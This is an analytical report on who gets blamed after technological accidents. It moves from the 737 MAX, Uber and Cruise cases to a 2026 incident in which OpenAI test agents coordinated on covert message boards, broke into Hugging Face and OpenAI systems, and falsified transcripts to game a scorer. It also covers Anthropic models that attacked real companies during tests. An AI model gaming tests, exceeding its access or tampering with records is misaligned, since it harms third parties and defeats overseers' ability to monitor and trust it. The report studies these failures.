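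Some evidence supported blaming the pilots. The day before the crash, another crew had met the same fault in the same plane, switched off the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. But Boeing had assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, and in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator, a delay that would have been catastrophic in flight. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test.

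In December 2018 FAA staff estimated the risk of leaving MCAS unchanged. Even assuming that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly, they predicted more than 15 fatal crashes over the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 planes. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction, expected by July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more planes in the meantime. On 14 February 2019 FAA officials told the committee's leaders that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off".

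Less than a month later, on 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people. This changed how people understood the first crash, because a poor crew might explain one accident, but two similar ones within five months suggested that the planes shared a fault. The Ethiopian pilots had the guidance issued after the Lion Air crash and switched off the motor, but by then the plane was flying too fast for them to reverse MCAS's changes by hand. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within three days, and the FAA was among the last to act.

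That spring, Boeing's chief executive and the FAA's acting head both suggested that the pilots had made mistakes. Indonesian investigators partly agreed, listing the Lion Air crew's performance among nine contributing factors, along with the design of MCAS and poor maintenance. The House committee placed far more of the blame on Boeing and the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a "culture of concealment" among the main factors the committee identified.

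The proposed remedies also shifted from pilots to software, and then to how the FAA approves planes. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the MAX had complied with the rules. The committee concluded that if a compliant plane could crash twice in five months, the rules needed repair. In December 2020, 21 months after the second crash, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change a plane's flight path without a pilot's instruction. It also gives the agency more control over the company employees who check designs on its behalf, protects whistleblowers and orders a review of assumptions about how pilots react. If Congress had blamed the pilots, the law might have dealt only with their training.

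### The Uber death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg was the first to be blamed. The next day, Tempe's police chief said that the crash would have been difficult to avoid because she had come out of the shadows. Attention then moved to Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. Police found that she had been streaming a television show on her phone.

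NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) also put Vasquez first. It gives her distraction as the probable cause, and concludes that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her less hard. But the investigators also found serious failures at Uber:

- The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist. It never predicted her path correctly.
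- Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests. Its own system would not brake hard if a crash had become unavoidable, even to reduce the force of the impact.
- The company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It had cameras that filmed its drivers but rarely checked the recordings.

People who watch a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, and the NTSB found that Uber had done too little to guard against this. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link in a long chain" of decisions by the company, according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019).

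Only the driver faced criminal charges. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation. The NTSB had also found her at fault, but it looks for ways to prevent another accident and does not assign legal blame, whereas a prosecutor has to decide whether somebody committed a crime. Convicting Vasquez would not make other test cars safer, so the NTSB addressed its six recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the federal road safety agency (NHTSA) and an association of state vehicle officials.

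Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but the state did not change its rules. In November 2019 the NTSB noted that other companies could still test cars there just as Uber had. Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, responded to the company's failures with new guidance in July 2018. It asked companies for a plan to manage risk and, for tests above 25 mph, either a second person in the car or extra driver training. State officials said the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the guidance. It was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied for a permit.

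Congress passed no law on self-driving cars after the crash. In September 2017 the House had approved a bill that would have made it easier to put them on the road and limited the states' power to regulate their design. The Senate's version was already struggling before the crash gave sceptical senators another reason to resist it, and it lapsed at the end of 2018. NHTSA did not follow the NTSB's recommendation to make safety plans compulsory, but in 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Another company got into trouble over that order in 2023.

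### Cruise in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driver fled. The taxi braked, ran over the woman and stopped, but its software had misclassified the collision, so it then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

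Cruise's first public statements focused on the human driver, who had caused the first collision. Cruise said the taxi had braked hard but left out the dragging, which its staff knew about by the next morning. Staff met several government agencies that day to discuss the crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later said that the video shown at its meeting had ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video.

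On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. Its main grounds were that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV did not need a new law to do this because California, unlike Arizona before the Tempe crash, already required permits and allowed the department to withdraw them.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's January 2024 report did not find that executives had set out to deceive regulators. According to the report, staff tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection interfered, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Cruise paid for the inquiry, so the finding on intent deserves some caution, but even by this account Cruise left regulators to discover the dragging, the most important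 fact, for themselves.

Cruise later paid $1.5 million to NHTSA over incomplete crash reports, $500,000 to settle a federal criminal charge of filing a false report, and $112,500 to another Californian regulator. These were small sums for General Motors, and losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business, although it gave cost and competition as its reasons.

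### How well the patterns hold

| Case | Who attracted blame first? | Did repetition change the interpretation? | Did a company pay for withholding or falsifying information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | The operators | No; few people had noticed the earlier incident | Yes, but over tests before the accident |
| Boeing 737 MAX | The pilots | Yes, decisively | Yes |
| Uber in Tempe | The victim, then the safety driver | There was no second death | No; this was not an issue in the case |
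| Cruise in San Francisco | The driver of the other car | Perhaps a little | Yes, and it was a main ground for the suspension |

In all four cases, blame first fell on somebody close to the accident, though not always the machine's operator. One likely reason is that this person's actions are the easiest to see. A camera recorded Vasquez looking down, but investigators needed months of interviews and documents to learn how Uber supervised its drivers. Companies and regulators also tend to speak first, and they benefit from an explanation that leaves them out. The public may readily accept such an explanation, since Awad and colleagues found that people often blame the human more when a human and a machine both fail. The first explanation was usually incomplete rather than false. The Kemeny Commission and the NTSB both kept the operator's mistake in their accounts and added the reasons for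 it.

The evidence on repetition comes mostly from Boeing, but the logic is sound. Suppose that after the Lion Air crash officials had put the chance that the crew was mainly to blame at 90%, and the chance that the design was dangerous at 10%. Suppose also that a similar crash within five months had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in the first case and a 1 in 10 chance in the second. After a second crash, the probability of a dangerous design would be:

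(0.10 × 0.1) ÷ (0.10 × 0.1 + 0.90 × 0.001) ≈ 92%

The figures are invented, but they show how one more accident can reverse a reasonable first judgement. Blame for car crashes shifted in a similar way, but more slowly, from drivers to the manufacturers Ralph Nader had criticised. *Risky Artificial Intelligence* (Lupo, 2023) attributes the shift partly to American road deaths, which had reached about 50,000 a year by 1966. Until then, safety policy had aimed mainly to prevent collisions through better roads, better driving and reliable brakes. Afterwards, policymakers accepted that some collisions would happen and required cars to protect the people inside.

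Repetition only helps if people connect the events. The incident at Davis-Besse could have shown that the operators at Three Mile Island were not unusually careless, but hardly anybody outside the industry knew about it. Cruise had a series of smaller incidents before October, and in August 2023 the DMV asked it to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine. These incidents probably made officials less patient in October, though the dragging and the missing information would have been serious on their own. Repetition is also not necessary, since the Kemeny Commission and the NTSB both looked beyond the operator after a single accident.

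Concealment was penalised separately in three of the cases, but how closely it was linked to the accident varied. In 1984 the company that ran Three Mile Island pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over false leak tests. BTW Media's *Three Mile Island control room instrumentation accountability* rightly warns against treating this as a verdict on the accident. The link was much closer for Boeing, which agreed in January 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, to resolve a charge of conspiring to deceive the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors did not charge the company with building a dangerous plane. Part of the blame for concealment also moved to an individual when prosecutors charged one of Boeing's former chief technical pilots with deceiving the FAA, but a jury acquitted him in 2022.

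Prosecutors and regulators may prefer such cases because they are simpler to prove. They can show that a company misled them by comparing what it said with what it knew, whereas proving that a design was negligent requires arguing about what engineers should have foreseen. But a fine for a false report doesn't correct the fault that caused the accident. In Tempe, Uber made serious safety mistakes but faced no charge of hiding them and no criminal penalty, which suggests that a company can also escape punishment for such mistakes when it isn't accused of deception.

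These are famous cases in which investigators found fault with a company, so they can't show how often the first person blamed was the main cause. They also differ from many AI incidents because an AI agent may work for hours with nobody at the controls. Early accounts might then focus on what the model did, as they focused on the pilots and on Vasquez, and take longer to reach the people who designed the test or ignored a warning. The company would also hold most of the logs. If it withheld them, regulators could penalise it for that alone, provided the law already required it to report the incident.

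## Was the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 scheming or error?

OpenAI held almost all the records of the intrusion into Hugging Face, so outsiders know mainly what the company chose to release. It published a technical report on 26 August 2026. On the same day Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, published an independent investigation with two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models. The reports agree on most of the facts.

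Both describe agents as "believing" or "wanting" things. These words are shorthand for what the agents wrote in their chains of thought, which may not fully or accurately explain why they acted.

### From a missing file to a break-in

The first warning signs came during training. On 8 May OpenAI gave an agent with no internet access a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents. According to its technical report, OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to get online through an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. It failed, but left a file behind. Four days later another agent used the same service to leave a note asking other agents for a file it needed. More agents found such notes and added their own, until the service worked as a message board. By 26 May some agents had also used it to reach the internet, and around that time a team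 at OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. A security tool raised an alarm the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but said the run did not have to stop. The agents' activity continued until it crashed the service on 4 July. This time responders discovered that agents had taken over the service. They rebuilt it, which wiped the message board, and testing resumed on 7 July.

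In each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack used an unreleased research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

By 8 July agents had reached the internet again and started new message boards. The main one began when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for ideas. Greenblatt and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online. The next day agents got into the company's systems, and about 700 joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers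 and downloaded four private collections of code before the company locked them out on 13 July.

The attack had slowed by then. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running simultaneously, and the investigators do not know why. Other agents turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full administrator control of a group of research computers.

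An alarm that day finally led OpenAI to stop the test. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. OpenAI told the public the next day.

### What the agents knew and what they hid

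The case for scheming begins with what the agents wrote about their own conduct. Greenblatt and colleagues checked a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often acknowledged that what they were doing was unintended, and found none that had decided the attack was part of its task. One agent wrote that breaking into an outside company was out of scope, but that it should carry on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

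A few agents refused. OpenAI quotes one that saw others running commands on Hugging Face's servers, called this "clearly unethical" and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it thought this would manipulate a real person. These cases make it harder to excuse the other agents by saying the models could not recognise a boundary. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

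A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered telling a human, and none in which an agent did so. One agent considered reporting some exposed credentials but decided that this wasn't its task.

They were also organised. Some agents handed out assignments and recruited volunteers, and the group developed conventions for holding or vetoing actions. One coordinator sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. They still got in each other's way. In one case an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, received none and went ahead.

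The most worrying evidence is that agents developed ways to make a transcript show a command the computer had not run, or a result it had not produced. The investigators found at least 96 transcripts with falsified entries, about 7% of those they examined. At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering. All the falsification the investigators noticed was small and obvious, such as a test in which an agent replaced the output of a harmless command with the word "SPOOFTEST". They point out that subtler falsification would have been harder to find.

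OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. That is difficult to reconcile with the independent investigators' finding of false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. The two accounts could both be right if the graders and monitors use records other than those transcripts. Otherwise, OpenAI's statement understates the problem.

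### A test that many agents could not pass

Nearly all of the agents' planning was about getting a passing score. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the specified way. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

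Much of the agents' effort also rested on a mistake. Within hours of starting the main board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the exercise, and submitting it would have earned full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer they expected, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search.

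The agents' stated motives fit this account. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. This was the main motive for about 60%, while roughly 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Many had only a vague hope of finding something useful.

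The mistake also explains the falsified records. Whenever the investigators saw an agent explain why it wanted to tamper with its transcript, it wanted to fool the automated scorer, not a person. The agents also wrote quite openly about cheating in their chains of thought, which an agent plotting against its developers would have a strong reason to hide. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise models for what they write in their reasoning, and the investigators suggest that the models may have learned not to worry about who reads it.

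The distinction between deceiving a scorer and deceiving a person can also be overstated. OpenAI uses scorers to find out what its models can do, so an agent that fools one misleads the people who rely on the result. Agents frequently reasoned about how to get past both companies' automated security checks. A few seem to have tried to mislead people at Hugging Face, for example by giving a malicious change to the company's code a bland, false description. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents tried to avoid detection by humans, but could not rule out stronger cases.

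Reward hacking does not fully explain how the agents treated each other. It should raise an agent's own score, yet many agents worked on problems that did not raise theirs, and some gave up their own chance of passing. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run early for an experiment. Others urged it to sacrifice itself, and it agreed that this was rational, partly because it thought it had already ruined its own chances. The group still aimed to cheat on a test, which is very different from secretly planning to escape human control, but the agents that gave up their own chances to help others were not just trying to pass.

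OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication developed from training that taught agents to work together. Some agents also mistook a peer's wishes for permission. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that this could do real harm. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued.

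### What OpenAI knew beforehand

The alert of 27 June is the strongest evidence of negligence. OpenAI's staff knew that agents were communicating without permission and using the package service to reach other parts of the network, but they let the run continue. If they had stopped the run and found out why the agents were doing this, the company would have had two weeks to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face.

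One team had seen the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage either did not know about the message board or did not grasp its significance. They therefore treated the outage as a security flaw to repair. Agents were back on the internet shortly after midnight on 8 July, within hours of the restart.

OpenAI deliberately ran the models without the filters that block dangerous requests from customers, because it wanted to measure their full hacking ability. Companies, including Anthropic, commonly do this in such tests, but it makes containment much more important. OpenAI relied on a package service that was itself connected to the internet and shared by many agents. It monitored the chain of thought in many of its training runs, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security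 team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, models taking ExploitGym were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when OpenAI gave them the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT.

OpenAI had also accidentally rewarded some of this behaviour. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way to access it, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that complex cheating and probing of computer systems became more common as the run went on. This supports both the error reading and the negligence reading, because the model learned the wrong behaviour from a process that OpenAI designed and was responsible for checking.

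OpenAI has a partial defence. It had tested the barriers around the agents, and the agents got through by combining previously unknown flaws. Its security team took the package service offline on 5 July, the day the team discovered that agents had taken it over. The company calls the incident an outlier that resulted from a rare combination of events. That is hard to accept in full, because agents had already set up a message board and reached the internet in May, and had taken over the package service in June. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

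Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI. The company has little reason to invent failures of its own, so its admissions are credible, but its account could omit other failures.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. In August the company found a fourth case. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls OpenAI's case the first publicly disclosed and verified one in which AI models compromised an uninvolved third party on their own, from start to finish. It was not the first time a model had broken into an outsider's systems, because Anthropic's fourth case dates from January.

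Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth | Not established |
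| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a company that shared a name with its fictional target | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library, which 15 systems installed | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation | No |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Eventually realised that the company was real | Yes, though it usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of the test |

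In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, largely because Claude had kept writing that what it saw was simulated. In September Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now attributed the incidents to two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

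Experiments on the Mythos 5 case led to much of this change. Anthropic restarted the model partway through its run and altered what it saw. Clearer evidence that the target was real made the model more likely to admit that it might do real harm, but it continued the attack until the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of the original evidence, they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real, so being deep in the task seems to have distorted the original model's judgement.

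Anthropic's assessment found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. These incidents therefore fit the error reading more clearly than OpenAI's, where agents did coordinate and some falsified records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate Claude incident that the company had not yet assessed. In that case, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute on 4 August, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

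There is evidence of negligence here too. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests noticed the open connection until July, months after the first break-in. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the connections beforehand or monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped.

Other companies have also recently disclosed cybersecurity incidents, and Anthropic recreated elements of some of them in its new tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of cases, across all the major AI companies, in which agents clearly violated the intentions of their developers or users. An unusual model or unusually poor security at one company is therefore less likely to explain the whole problem.

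### What the investigators could not examine

The independent inquiry into OpenAI's models was narrow. Greenblatt and his colleagues agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, one of which the company had added. These covered what the agents did and why, whether they hid it, and whether the test had contributed. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or response, so its report offers little basis for judging whether OpenAI was negligent.

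OpenAI also chose the dates. The period in scope formally began on 26 June, but almost all the data came from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. That left out the message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own network after 13 July. Omitting the attack matters more for judging whether the agents were scheming, because by 19 July they had administrator access to OpenAI's systems and so had more opportunity than before to alter records or secure lasting access for themselves. OpenAI says it removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, but no outsider has reported on the models' reasoning for creating them.

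OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the independent report. It let the investigators quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning verbatim, and they had to paraphrase the rest. They say that, apart from redactions they point out, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. They acknowledge that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

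The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They started with about 80 transcripts and had about 285 by the second visit, which OpenAI later estimated covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, they received a nearly complete set and learned for the first time that agents had successfully falsified entries. If the inquiry had ended in early August, it would have missed one of the most important pieces of evidence for scheming.

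The investigators had so much material that they had to hand most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One failed to make clear that the disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious and deceptive. The investigators noticed no outright lying, but they are not confident they would have caught it.

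They could not run the research model either, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. They therefore could not change the evidence and see whether the model behaved as its stated reasons implied, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The conclusion that OpenAI's agents wanted to fool only a scorer therefore depends heavily on the agents' own words, the kind of evidence that had misled Anthropic in July. Anthropic has agreed to give METR broader access for its own inquiry, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, for an initial eight weeks.

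### How far the evidence supports each reading

Whether the intrusion was scheming depends on the definition. Agents that falsified their records to cheat arguably meet the looser definition, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues use. There is much less evidence that the agents met the stricter definition, which requires long-term concealment. They wrote down their plans where OpenAI could read them, seldom tried to hide from people, and were mostly trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set. Strict scheming is therefore unlikely in the days the investigators studied, but there is little evidence about 13 to 19 July.

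Error explains the agents' motives better than scheming does, as long as "error" isn't taken to imply innocence. The agents were wrong about the scorer, but many of them knew they had no permission to attack Hugging Face. Anthropic's word "recklessness" describes this better than "malfunction" does.

The negligence reading has the strongest evidence because it depends on dated events that OpenAI has admitted rather than on what a model was thinking. To determine whether the company was legally negligent, a court would still have to decide what a careful developer should have understood on 27 June, when few people had seen agents behave like this.

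The transcripts from 13 to 19 July could strengthen either of the other two readings. The case for scheming would be much stronger if they showed agents altering logs to mislead OpenAI's staff, or keeping their access for use after the test ended. The error reading would be hard to dispute if they showed the same preoccupation with an imaginary scorer.

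## Who told which story about the intrusion, and what did the public accept?

Companies, journalists and campaigners were telling the public what the intrusion meant long before investigators had read the transcripts. Between 16 July and 26 August 2026, the companies described it first as an attack by an unknown hacker, then as a test that had gone wrong, and finally as a warning for the whole industry.

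### From an unknown attacker to a "warning shot"

The first public account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), described a crime in which an unknown attacker had used a system of autonomous AI agents. The company did not know which model the agents ran on. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. Both suggestions implied that a person had misused a model to carry out the attack.

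Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) raised the prospect of state hackers and criminals developing similar tools. It also reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. If OpenAI had never traced the attack to its own test, supporters of a ban might have cited the attack as evidence, even though the models responsible were closed.

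OpenAI came forward on 21 July with an announcement whose title described the two companies as working together to address a security incident. OpenAI (2026) called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". It said that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving a test, and that it had deliberately made them less likely to refuse dangerous requests. It did not mention the warning signs of May and June, which it disclosed only in August.

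Journalists reported this announcement differently. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) stressed that the models had hacked Hugging Face to cheat. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* was more neutral. A Bloomberg story, republished as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026), described the intrusion as an accident. Fatimah's headline said that a model "went rogue", and so did the German broadcaster DW, which added that OpenAI had lost control. The four headlines and DW's article are not a representative sample, but all four headlines were about what the models had done, and none led with the company's carelessness, much as early accounts of the Tempe crash left out Uber's decisions.

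Attention soon moved towards OpenAI. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that by 24 July other AI executives wanted more details from the company. Hugging Face then released an account of the attack that came to 23 pages when printed, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its announcement. Forlini (2026) contrasted the two in the headline *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

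On 26 August OpenAI admitted that the incident should never have occurred and called it a "warning shot". It also predicted that other developers' models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable, presenting the event as a problem for the whole industry and not just for OpenAI. Axios's headline that day instead focused on the missed warning signs.

### Klonick's three narratives

Writing on 29 July, between OpenAI's two main accounts, Klonick sorted the reactions into three narratives according to how each explained the intrusion.

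The first story is that the intrusion happened because OpenAI's models are so good. Klonick's main example is Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, who thanked OpenAI and found it "quite mind-blowing" that the models had done all this on their own.

In the second narrative, the models are also very good, but this makes them dangerous. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risk of human extinction from AI, argued that the breach showed the threat from superintelligent AI. He compared the most advanced models to biological weapons and renewed his call for an international ban on developing superintelligence. Klonick also places Sean Cassidy, head of information security at the financial technology company Plaid, in this group because he spoke of "the most important day in information security". He did not mention extinction in that remark, so he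 may have been closer to the first group.

In the third narrative, OpenAI's incompetence caused the intrusion. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Jake Williams of IANS Research strongly suspected a failure of control in OpenAI's testing laboratory, and asked why any business would trust the company with sensitive data again. Klonick largely agrees with them.

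Klonick's narratives only partly match the scheming, error and negligence readings. The first two give the same account of what the models did but differ over whether to admire it or fear it. The third is the negligence reading. Nobody on her list mainly defends the error reading, although OpenAI's word "hyperfocused" came close to it. That word also fits much of what investigators later found about the agents' motives. Perhaps the error reading had few defenders because it gave campaigners no dangerous machine or careless company to point to.

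The critics were right that OpenAI had been careless, but partly wrong about how. Klonick wrote that someone had "left the door open". The day before, OpenAI had said the agents had no direct internet access and had got out through a previously unknown flaw. The alarm of 27 June is better evidence of carelessness, but it became public only in August.

People worried about AI risk could overstate their case too. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who said many people he knew were claiming that the incident proved current alignment techniques do not work. Shlegeris thought this argument was invalid because he suspected that OpenAI had not applied those techniques to some of the models. He feared that people who made the argument would look foolish when more evidence came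 out.

Other people rejected the whole discussion. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the journalist Casey Newton describes the replies he received on Bluesky. Some argued that there was nothing to worry about because software has no intentions. Others said the models were only reproducing hacker stories and science fiction from their training data. Newton answered that a company can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them, and that Hugging Face had been robbed whatever the models' inner life was like.

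### Was OpenAI advertising?

Klonick accused OpenAI of turning an apology into an advertisement. In her reading, the company described its failure as proof that its models were extraordinarily capable while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It had also brought Hugging Face into its "trusted access" programme, which lets approved security teams use its models for defence, and the announcement encouraged other defenders to apply. Klonick borrowed the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for warnings about a technology that also advertise its power.

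She did not accuse OpenAI of staging the break-in, but some of Newton's correspondents did. He called that idea ridiculous, because OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and become involved in a police matter. He also doubted the milder claim that OpenAI gained from how it told the story, since few customers would want a model that might attack other companies. (Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, as he discloses.)

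By emphasising the models' abilities, OpenAI also risked strengthening the argument that it should stop developing them. In its safety policy, the company promises to halt development of any model with "critical" hacking ability until it has adequate safeguards, and Newton reports that safety experts thought the intrusion showed such ability.

Alexander replied that no company would invent an incident that forced it into an expensive pause in training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company paused training after the incident. Alexander added that he would change his mind if it turned out that OpenAI had needed to reorganise its computers anyway. In August OpenAI wrote that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, was still on hold. It said the work on safeguards had caused "significant cost and delays", but gave no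 figure.

The pause is good evidence against a publicity stunt, but it does not rebut Klonick's charge, because a company can suffer a real loss and still describe it in flattering terms. Her charge fits the July announcement quite well, but the August account less so, because admitting to missed warnings does little to sell a product.

### Was Hugging Face promoting open models?

Hugging Face hosts open models and gains when more people use them, so it had its own interest in how people understood the attack. In its July notice, the company said that its staff had tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying malicious commands from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on the company's own computers and used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded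 events in hours, a job they said would usually take days.

Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf went further. Claims Journal quotes him as saying that defenders need powerful tools "within hours or even minutes" instead of a "closed-door, vetted application program". OpenAI had just offered Hugging Face a place in such a programme. The two companies praised each other's cooperation, but each recommended a remedy that suited its own business.

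Alexander accepts that the story is true but calls Delangue's use of it "spin". Delangue had shared posts that credited GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, with a "heroic stand" against OpenAI's models. Alexander points out that GLM-5.2 only studied the records afterwards and did not identify the culprit. But he overstates his case when he writes that OpenAI's models got everything they wanted. Hugging Face had locked the agents out on 13 July, and the attack did not improve their test scores.

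The argument had supporters outside Hugging Face. The software developer Willison (2026) thought the incident made the strongest case yet that unequal access to models harms security. Within a week of OpenAI's announcement, the chip company Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools. Newton regards the alliance mainly as lobbying against limits on open models.

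A serious objection to drawing a general lesson from the episode is that an open model as capable as OpenAI's might help attackers more than defenders. If someone misuses a closed model, its developer can suspend the account and call the police, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. The company said explicitly in its July notice that it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models, which was a more careful position than some of the notice's admirers took. Its experience supports the narrower remedy of giving security teams quick access to models that will examine malicious code.

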